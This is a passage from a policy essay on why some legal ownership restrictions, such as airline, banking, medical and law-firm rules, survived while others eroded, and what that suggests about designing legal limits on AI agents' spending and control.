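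The FDIC has become more willing to approve industrial banks. Between January and June 2026 it conditionally approved four, including banks for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. Nissan withdrew its application in August (Sanneh 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*). Warren and Kim want the FDIC to stop approvals again so that Congress can close the exception.

The exception will let the carmakers own and largely control these banks, but with conditions. A parent company must let the FDIC examine its books and can't supply half or more of the bank's directors. Ford's bank must start with $1.5 billion of capital and keep capital equal to at least 15% of its assets, about three times the usual standard for a well-capitalised bank. Congress has also tightened the separation between banking and commerce at times. In 1999 it closed a different exception by stopping commercial companies from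 buying savings institutions.

### Medical practices

More than 30 states restrict companies from owning medical practices or employing doctors to treat patients. Courts and lawmakers developed most of these restrictions in the first half of the twentieth century, with strong support from doctors' associations, to keep investors from influencing treatment. Insurers, hospital companies and private equity firms have since found ways to invest, and many states exempt hospitals.

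A management company is the usual way around the ban. Suppose private equity investors want to buy a group of skin clinics. A doctor still owns the clinics on paper, while the investors own a separate company that supplies the buildings, the staff who don't treat patients, the billing and the software. The clinics pay this company a fee that can take most of their profit.

In many arrangements, the doctor also signs an agreement that limits their right to sell the clinics and lets the management company choose the next owner. The company can then replace an owner who disagrees with it, perhaps for a token price. The doctor holds legal title but has little chance of using it against the investors. A patient who looked up the clinics' owner would find only the doctor's name.

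The Physicians Advocacy Institute estimated that about 78% of American doctors worked for hospitals or other companies by January 2024. This suggests that the bans have done little to keep doctors independent, though the figure doesn't measure evasion because it includes doctors whose hospitals can lawfully employ them.

A 2025 Oregon law tries to return control of medical practices to their legal owners. It bars a management company's owners and employees from owning or controlling most of a practice the company manages. It also restricts agreements that let the company replace a practice's owner, and gives existing companies until 2029 to comply. If Oregon's doctors start changing or ending their management contracts after that, the ownership ban will have regained some of its effect.

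### Law firms

Nearly every state bars people who aren't lawyers from owning a share in a law firm. The American Bar Association adopted an early version of this rule in 1928, and states base their current rules on a later ABA model. Investors want a share of the profits, and some lawyers want outside money for technology and growth. Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026) presents two law professors' argument that outside ownership would increase competition and help people who can't afford a lawyer.

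Law firms have now begun using management companies, a structure taken from medicine. In October 2026 Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a California firm that defends insurance cases, created one so that the private equity firm Charlesbank could invest. The deal was reportedly worth $700 million (Lewallen, *Kirkland and Weil advise as US insurance firm takes PE investment*, 2026). Larger firms may follow. LawFuel's *BigLaw's Private Equity Moment* (2026) reports that Paul Weiss, Quinn Emanuel and Proskauer have talked to private equity investors.

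Suppose a law firm earns $100 million a year, pays its lawyers $40 million and spends $35 million on everything else, which leaves a profit of $25 million. The partners set up a management company to supply everything except the lawyers, sell it to investors and agree to pay it $50 million a year. The investors make $15 million a year, or 60% of the profit, without owning any of the law firm. The partners keep the other $10 million, plus the money from the sale. The fee must be a reasonable price for the services, because lawyers may not share their legal fees with outsiders.

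Receiving most of the profit doesn't necessarily give the investors control. The partners might still choose their clients and run their cases. It would be more worrying if the investors could set the firm's budget, block the hiring of lawyers or charge a ruinous penalty for ending the contract.

Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry* reports that in 2026 Illinois banned its lawyers from sharing fees with outside-owned firms in other states and tried to restrict management companies. Dealmakers expect well-structured deals to continue, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *PE's Law Firm Roll-Up Strategy Faces New Guardrails, But Not Roadblocks* (2026). They earn money from such deals, but they also know what investors are still willing to buy.

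Arizona's supreme court abolished the state's ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms, effective 2021, hoping to encourage new services and make legal help easier to get. A non-lawyer can now own part of a licensed firm and take part in its decisions, as Rich, Porte and colleagues (2025) explain in *So You Want to Start an Arizona Alternative Business Structure?*. The state checks the background of anyone with decision-making authority or at least a 10% stake, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each firm must also have a compliance lawyer.

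The Arizona Supreme Court granted 51 licences in 2024 and refused none, according to the *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025). This could mean that the checks are weak, or that unsuitable applicants withdraw or never apply. By April 2026 Arizona had approved more than 150 applications, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

Licensing has let Arizona tighten its rules without restoring the ban. Since March 2026, licensed firms must do more than refer clients to other lawyers, and must do some of their work for people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). Arizona's regulators know who owns and runs these firms, while a regulator elsewhere may have to read a management contract to find out who controls a firm that lawyers own on paper.

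Arizona's change hasn't forced other states to follow. Washington State has approved a pilot, but California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted their lawyers' dealings with outside-owned firms from other states.

### Glass-Steagall

Two other restrictions on American banks did not survive. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. J.P. Morgan had to split off its investment banking business, which became Morgan Stanley.

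By the 1970s commercial banks were losing customers to companies that the Glass-Steagall Act barely restricted. Savers moved money into funds that paid more interest than banks legally could, and large companies borrowed by selling short-term debt to investors. Banks asked their regulators for permission to compete. *The Glass-Steagall Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes how regulators interpreted the Act to allow banks to do more and more, usually with the courts' approval.

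The clearest example is the Glass-Steagall Act's rule against banks having affiliates (sister companies) "engaged principally" in securities. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from otherwise forbidden securities business without being principally engaged in it. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in 1996.

Those percentages understate the change, because an affiliate with more permitted business could also do more forbidden business. Suppose an affiliate earned $300 million trading government bonds, which the Act allowed.

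| Limit on forbidden business | Most the affiliate could earn from it |
|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | $15.8 million |
| 10% of revenue | $33.3 million |
| 25% of revenue | $100 million |

The limit rose fivefold, but the maximum revenue the affiliate could earn from otherwise forbidden business rose more than sixfold. By 1999 the Federal Reserve had approved at least 41 such affiliates.

In 1998 Citicorp, which owned a large bank, merged with Travelers, which owned an insurer and an investment bank. Unless the law changed, the new company, Citigroup, would have had to sell much of its insurance business within a few years. In November 1999 Congress repealed the limits on affiliates. This ended what *Structuring the Financial Service Conglomerates of the Future* (Wagner, 2000) describes as a twenty-year effort to expand banks' powers. Some of Glass-Steagall remains in force. For example, an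 investment bank still can't accept deposits itself, although it can now have a sister company that does.

### Interstate branching

The McFadden Act of 1927 effectively stopped American national banks from opening branches in other states. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 stopped bank holding companies from buying banks in another state unless that state agreed. Rival companies helped bring this about, according to *How the Bank Holding Company Act helped shape modern banking consolidation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes much financial regulation.

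Large banks wanted to expand, and small banks wanted protection from them. In the 1970s, Maine agreed to admit banks from any state that admitted Maine's banks. Most other states passed similar laws over the next 15 years. Congress allowed interstate mergers and branches in 1994, and the branching rules took full effect in 1997. In 2010, it removed most of the remaining limits on opening new branches in other states.

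Cash machines, postal banking and telephones had made the old limits less useful to small banks by letting customers use a distant bank without visiting a branch. The economists Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found that states where small banks were stronger took longer to relax their branching rules, which suggests that the people a rule protects can delay its end.

### The cases compared

| Outcome | Restriction | Who wanted it gone | What changed | Position in 2026 |
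|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Foreign ownership of airlines (1926) | Airlines short of money and foreign investors | Congress tightened the limit in 1938, and regulators later allowed more non-voting shares | Foreigners may hold 25% of the votes, and Americans must have actual control |
| Held | Jones Act (1920) | Refiners, traders and other users of shipping | Emergency waivers | In force, with waivers for approved voyages |
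| Held | Banking and commerce (1956) | Retailers, carmakers and technology companies | An exception for industrial banks in 1987 | In force, with more industrial banks winning approval |
| Held | Non-lawyer ownership of law firms outside Arizona (1928) | Investors and some law firms | Management companies, and a few state pilots | In force, but investors are starting to buy management companies |
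| Held in form only | Corporate ownership of medical practices (early 1900s) | Insurers, hospital companies and private equity | Management companies and exemptions for hospitals | Bans in more than 30 states, with Oregon trying to restore doctors' control |
| Fell | Non-lawyer ownership of law firms in Arizona | Arizona's supreme court and would-be investors | Licences for outside owners from 2021 | More than 150 approved applications |
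| Fell | Glass-Steagall's limits on affiliates (1933) | Commercial banks and, later, other financial companies | Broader interpretation, then repeal in 1999 | Repealed, though other parts of the Act remain |
| Fell | Interstate branching (1927) | Large banks | State laws, then federal laws in 1994 and 2010 | Repealed |

Two of these classifications are debatable. The law firm rule still keeps lawyers in charge of most firms, but it could move to "held in form only" within a few years if management companies spread and take control. Some doctors with management companies still run their own practices, so the medical bans still have some effect.

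Even so, the airline limit and the Jones Act have lasted about a century and still determine who may run these businesses. Competition therefore does not always defeat legal limits on ownership, though it plausibly defeats many of them.

### Why some restrictions lasted

People who profit from a restriction have a reason to defend it. Shipbuilders and ship crews defend the Jones Act, and small banks oppose industrial banks. Community banks urged the FDIC to reconsider after it approved Ford's and General Motors' banks. But American Banker's *ILCs rankle banks, but other priorities mute opposition* suggests that banks now care more about other issues, which may make the restriction weaker.

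Groups that defend an ownership restriction can also change sides. Investment companies went to court in the 1970s to keep banks out of their business, but by the late 1990s many large financial companies wanted to merge with banks. A restriction is also harder to maintain if investors can pay the people it protects to help get around it. A ban on outside owners protects the professional independence of doctors and lawyers, but a partner near retirement may prefer a share of $700 million.

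Whether an ownership restriction survives depends more on whether the licence covers the people who have control than on whether the government can withdraw it. Banks also needed licences under the rules that fell. The Transportation Department could refuse to let Virgin America fly until Virgin Group gave up some influence. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but the management company usually has no medical licence to lose.

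Visible ownership makes a rule easier to enforce, but it doesn't guarantee political support. A bank branch is easy to spot because the bank's name is above the door, yet the branching limits did not survive. A contract that lets a management company replace a clinic's owner is much harder to see, which is one reason the medical bans became weak.

Whether a rule survives probably also depends on how much companies gain by evading it. Airlines can cooperate through alliances without breaking the ownership limit, so they gain less by fighting it. A commercial bank that obeyed Glass-Steagall in the 1980s left a large and growing business to its competitors. But these gains are hard to measure in advance, and in hindsight it is too easy to assume they were large wherever a rule fell.

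This section covers only eight cases, all American and all well known. Well-known restrictions may be unusually durable, or they may be well known because they collapsed. Three of the cases concern banks, so they aren't independent of one another. With so few cases, several explanations fit the results about equally well. A fairer test would be to list every ownership restriction in federal law in 1950, including those now forgotten, and record what happened to each.

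### Which causes would be present for AI agents

A law that stopped AI agents from owning property would probably last, because companies would gain little by breaking it. A company that wants an agent to manage $10 million can keep the money in its own name. This resembles a clinic that a doctor legally owns but a management company controls, except that nobody would need to hide the arrangement because it would be legal.

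Companies would have more reason to fight a limit on what agents may control in high-speed trading, where lifting it would gain them a lot, than in moving spare cash, where it would gain them little.

Such a limit would also have fewer organised defenders than the Jones Act. Accounts clerks and purchasing managers might want to protect their jobs, but they have no lobby as strong as the shipping industry's. Banks that must refund bad payments could be more powerful allies, though they might come to oppose the limit if they began to earn more from agents' payments than they lost on refunds.

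Regulators already license banks and brokers, and could require them to limit what agents do. That would cover most ordinary money, but not cryptocurrency in a wallet whose key an agent holds. Control would also be harder to detect than ownership, since an agent can log in as the account's owner.

Airlines and law firms could obey their ownership rules and still compete with their rivals on equal terms. Every American airline faces the same limit on how much of its voting stock foreigners can hold, and US law generally stops foreign airlines from carrying passengers between American cities. A law firm that turns away investors competes mostly with other firms that must do the same. Commercial banks under Glass-Steagall, by contrast, were losing business to companies that could offer what the banks couldn't.

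In the earlier game between two shopping companies, both would gain from a law that made them keep requiring human approval, but each would still be tempted to evade it. If customers could easily switch to a foreign service or an agent running on their own computer, the two companies would be in much the same position as the commercial banks and might lobby together for repeal.

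## Whether the wording of a limit can protect it

Lawmakers can write a limit on agents as a sum of money, a ban or a liability rule, and can apply it to agents, principals or banks. These choices make no lasting difference if competition defeats limits however lawmakers word them. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) comes close to that view about company law. American states compete to attract companies, and a company can move to another state if it dislikes the rules. LoPucki argues that this makes it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities".

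### Who owes the money

Current law generally treats an AI agent as its user's tool. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Federal law also upholds contracts made by software if the software's actions are legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

A household whose agent orders 400 pairs of shoes instead of one may therefore owe the shop for all of them. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country adopts it, would also treat the order as the household's unless the two had agreed otherwise. But the shop couldn't rely on the order if the household couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that.

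An agent can't own assets, make contracts or bear liability in its own name, according to Clifford Chance's roundtable notes. If one wallet pays another and neither belongs to a legal person, the blockchain records a payment that the law doesn't recognise.

These rules decide who owes the money. They don't limit how much an agent may spend, or require anyone to approve it.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

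The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. One of them, North Dakota, dropped its proposed ban and only defined the word "person" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee also narrowed its bill, which originally defined "life" and "natural person" as well. The Senate cut it down to a single clarification (LegiList, *SB 837*), and the bill became law in April 2026 (FastDemocracy).

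Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2 but died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026). The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, and Fox News describes a similar one in Missouri.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI | Law since 2022 |
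| North Dakota | Defines "person" without banning AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would have barred personhood for AI | Failed in 2026 |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning property or running companies | Introduced in 2025, pending in June 2026 |
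| Missouri | Would bar AI from owning property or holding corporate roles | Introduced |

The four laws in force concern legal status and don't stop an agent from spending or moving someone else's money. Several of the bills were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

Ohio's bill goes further and would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also deny AI systems recognition as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title" to property, and attribute any assets they manage to the person responsible for the systems. Despite the word "controlling", the bill settles who owns an account but doesn't appear to stop the owner from letting an agent run it.

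Corporations remain legal persons under the Idaho and Utah laws. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI.

### A company with no people in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software can already get most of the practical benefits of personhood through a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

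1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, which means its only owner.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, its private rulebook, under which it does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue. A law like Utah's may not apply to it, because the legal person is the company, not the software.

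Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue without members. The model law behind more than twenty states' LLC statutes dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern replies in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that the 90-day rule is a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute sets 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

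Bayern has other designs in case courts side with Scherer. Two LLCs could own each other. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to promise always to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the software would stay in charge even though the company had many human members.

Only one state has to allow this, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed. Operating agreements are also private, so outsiders may never learn that software runs the company. LoPucki fears that criminals would benefit most.

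But the LLC could have trouble opening an American bank account, because banks generally have to identify a person who controls the company first, and this one has nobody to name. The founder could lie, or use a cryptocurrency wallet instead. Bayern accepts that the LLC would be subject to the same outside regulation as any other, so a rule about which payments a bank may make would apply to it wherever it was formed. LoPucki's argument is stronger against limits on who may run a company than against limits on what a company may do.

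### Six ways to write a limit

The examples below are hypothetical. The third column names the form of erosion that seems most likely to weaken each design.

| Design | Example | Main threat | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | An agent may spend £100 a month without approval | Looser threshold | Each new figure, published beside the rise in prices |
| Indexed cap | The same £100, rising each year with consumer prices | Reinterpretation of what the cap covers | Total spending by agents, inside and outside the cap |
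| Ban with power to exempt | A person must approve every payment by an agent unless the regulator exempts it | Exemption | A public list of exemptions and the share of spending they cover |
| Ban on holding title | No agent may own property | A person who owns in name only | Records of who can move the money |
| Duty on payment firms | Firms must refuse an agent's payment unless a person approved it or a mandate covering it | Reinterpretation of vague mandates as consent | The share of payments made under mandates, and how broad the mandates are |
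| Strict liability | The principal pays for any harm the agent causes, even without being at fault | Exemption through companies that can't pay | Court awards that nobody pays |

Inflation tightens a fixed cap. At 3% a year, £100 will buy in ten years only what £74 buys today. Companies would then have a fair reason to ask for an increase, and could use it to ask for too much. Raising the cap to £134 would just keep up with prices, while raising it to £200 would increase it by about half in real terms.

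An indexed cap removes that reason to reopen the rule. The SEC already indexes the revenue limit for newly public companies, which has risen from $1 billion to $1.235 billion as a result. Companies that want agents to spend more than an indexed cap allows must argue openly for a higher one or find payments that the cap doesn't count. If a court decided that a £100 household cap applied separately to each of the household's five agents, the household's limit would rise to £500 without any change in the published figure. The choice of index also matters, because a £100 cap tied to online spending would reach £216 after ten years if that spending grew by 8% a year.

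A regulator with the power to grant exemptions can loosen a rule without asking lawmakers, so it is useful for exemptions to expire. Each renewal of the Jones Act waiver needed a new public decision. The Regulatory Review suggests putting expiry dates on the bans themselves, and says Oklahoma could have given its personhood bill a ten-year limit. That makes sense for a claim about consciousness, where the science may change, but it would be risky for a spending limit, because opponents could end the limit just by blocking its renewal.

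A duty on payment firms doesn't depend on where a company was formed, but it misses payments that bypass regulated firms. According to Clifford Chance's notes, most of the infrastructure for autonomous machine payments is being built largely outside existing regulation. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests shops might also have to verify an agent's authority before completing a sale. That would add a second check, which would also cover some payments that don't go through a bank.

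Strict liability has no threshold to raise, but lawmakers still have to define who pays. Ohio's bill makes the "owner or user" responsible for any harm an AI system causes. Its definition of an owner includes a company that creates an AI system, but another clause makes developers liable only for defects. Courts would have to decide which clause applied to an AI company. The bill also protects parent companies in most cases, but not if someone deliberately left a subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages.

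Congress can override a state's limit however well it is worded. HPPR reports that President Trump has ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considers too burdensome, and that his administration has urged Congress to override some of them. As of June 2026, there was no sign that the task force had sued a state.

### Three hard cases

Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. A harder case is a company with £2 million whose only director signs every payment the agent proposes. An even harder case is a trustee, the legal owner of investments held for other people, who reads an agent's advice and always follows it.

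| Design | £100 monthly budget | Director who signs everything | Trustee who follows advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Allowed | Not covered, because the director approves each payment | Not covered, because the trustee makes each decision |
| Indexed cap | Allowed, and the budget can rise with prices | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban with power to exempt | Illegal until the regulator exempts it | Not covered | Not covered |
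| Ban on holding title | Not covered, because the user owns the money | Not covered, because the company owns the money | Not covered, because the trustee owns the investments |
| Duty on payment firms | The firm enforces the budget | The firm sees a valid approval | The firm sees the trustee's own instruction |
| Strict liability | The user pays for harm to others | The company pays, up to £2 million | The trustee pays, even after taking care |

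Most of the designs can easily accommodate the small budget. Pinsent Masons suggests asking whether the user gave the agent the budget and then whether each payment stayed within the budget's terms. Under the ban with power to exempt, small budgets would be an obvious candidate for exemption. If the regulator exempted spending up to £100 a month, the ban would become a fixed cap.

In the other two cases, the agent could decide how to use every pound without breaching a ban on holding title. The caps, the ban with exemptions and the payment duty do not cover these cases either, because a person formally makes every decision.

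Older duties cover these people. English law requires a company to have at least one human director, who must exercise independent judgement. A director who signs everything may be breaking that duty, but if they also own all the shares, nobody inside the company has a reason to sue. Creditors may find out only when the company fails.

Trustees have beneficiaries who can complain. In the 1983 English case Turner v Turner, trustees had signed whatever documents the man who set up the trust put in front of them. The court set aside their decisions because the trustees had never really considered them. A court can therefore refuse to count a signature as a decision. But the trustee in the hard case does read the advice, and following good advice is usually lawful. English trustees must normally consider advice from a suitably qualified person before investing, so a trustee who consulted only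 software might still be in breach.

Lawmakers could try to cover the director by applying the limit to every payment that an agent *selects*, whoever approves it, but the limit would then also cover an office manager who asks a chatbot which printer to buy. Bayern sees no clear line between a company that software runs and one that people run by following procedures, and notes that one cooperating person is enough to give software practical authority. He also considers that arrangement fragile, because a sole owner can change the rules and take the profits. The director can likewise stop signing at any time, unlike the members of the 1,000-person LLC.

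A better rule might require companies above a certain size to test their directors with planted false payments and report how many the directors refuse. This rule would be much harder to satisfy just by signing.

### The case for liability alone

Some people think strict limits would give up benefits for little protection. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Pinsent Masons. Some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable thought existing payment rules could deal with retail mandates without a wholly new liability regime. The American Law Institute's *Autonomous Organizations* describes Bayern's view that even companies without people could give software useful new ways to interact with the law.

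Suppose an agent saves a household 5% on £600 of groceries a month, and its mistakes cost 1%. The household gains £24. If a law lets the agent spend only £100 a month without approval, the gain falls to £4. The household could recover most of the difference by approving orders beyond the cap, so the cap does little harm. It would do much more harm to a trader whose chance to profit disappears in milliseconds, before anyone could approve the trade.

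Strict liability lets principals choose the precautions that cost them least, and approving a payment in name only doesn't free them from liability. Of the six designs, only this one gives the director who signs everything a new reason to read the payments. But it may be too harsh on the trustee, who would have to pay for losses even after taking good advice with care. Trustees might then ignore an agent that invests better than they do.

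Liability works badly when the principal can't pay. If the director's company caused £5 million of harm, it could pay only the £2 million it has, leaving £3 million unpaid. The owner can lose no more than the company is worth, so they might accept risks that someone facing the full bill would refuse. Strict liability also doesn't help the household when its own agent wastes its money, because the household would only owe the money to itself.

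Compulsory insurance could pay the unpaid £3 million, but lawmakers would have to set a minimum level of cover, and inflation weakens a fixed minimum. From 1967 until 2025, California required drivers to carry at least $15,000 of cover for injury to one person. By the time it doubled that figure in 2025, prices had risen more than ninefold, so the requirement had lost most of its value without anyone voting to loosen it.
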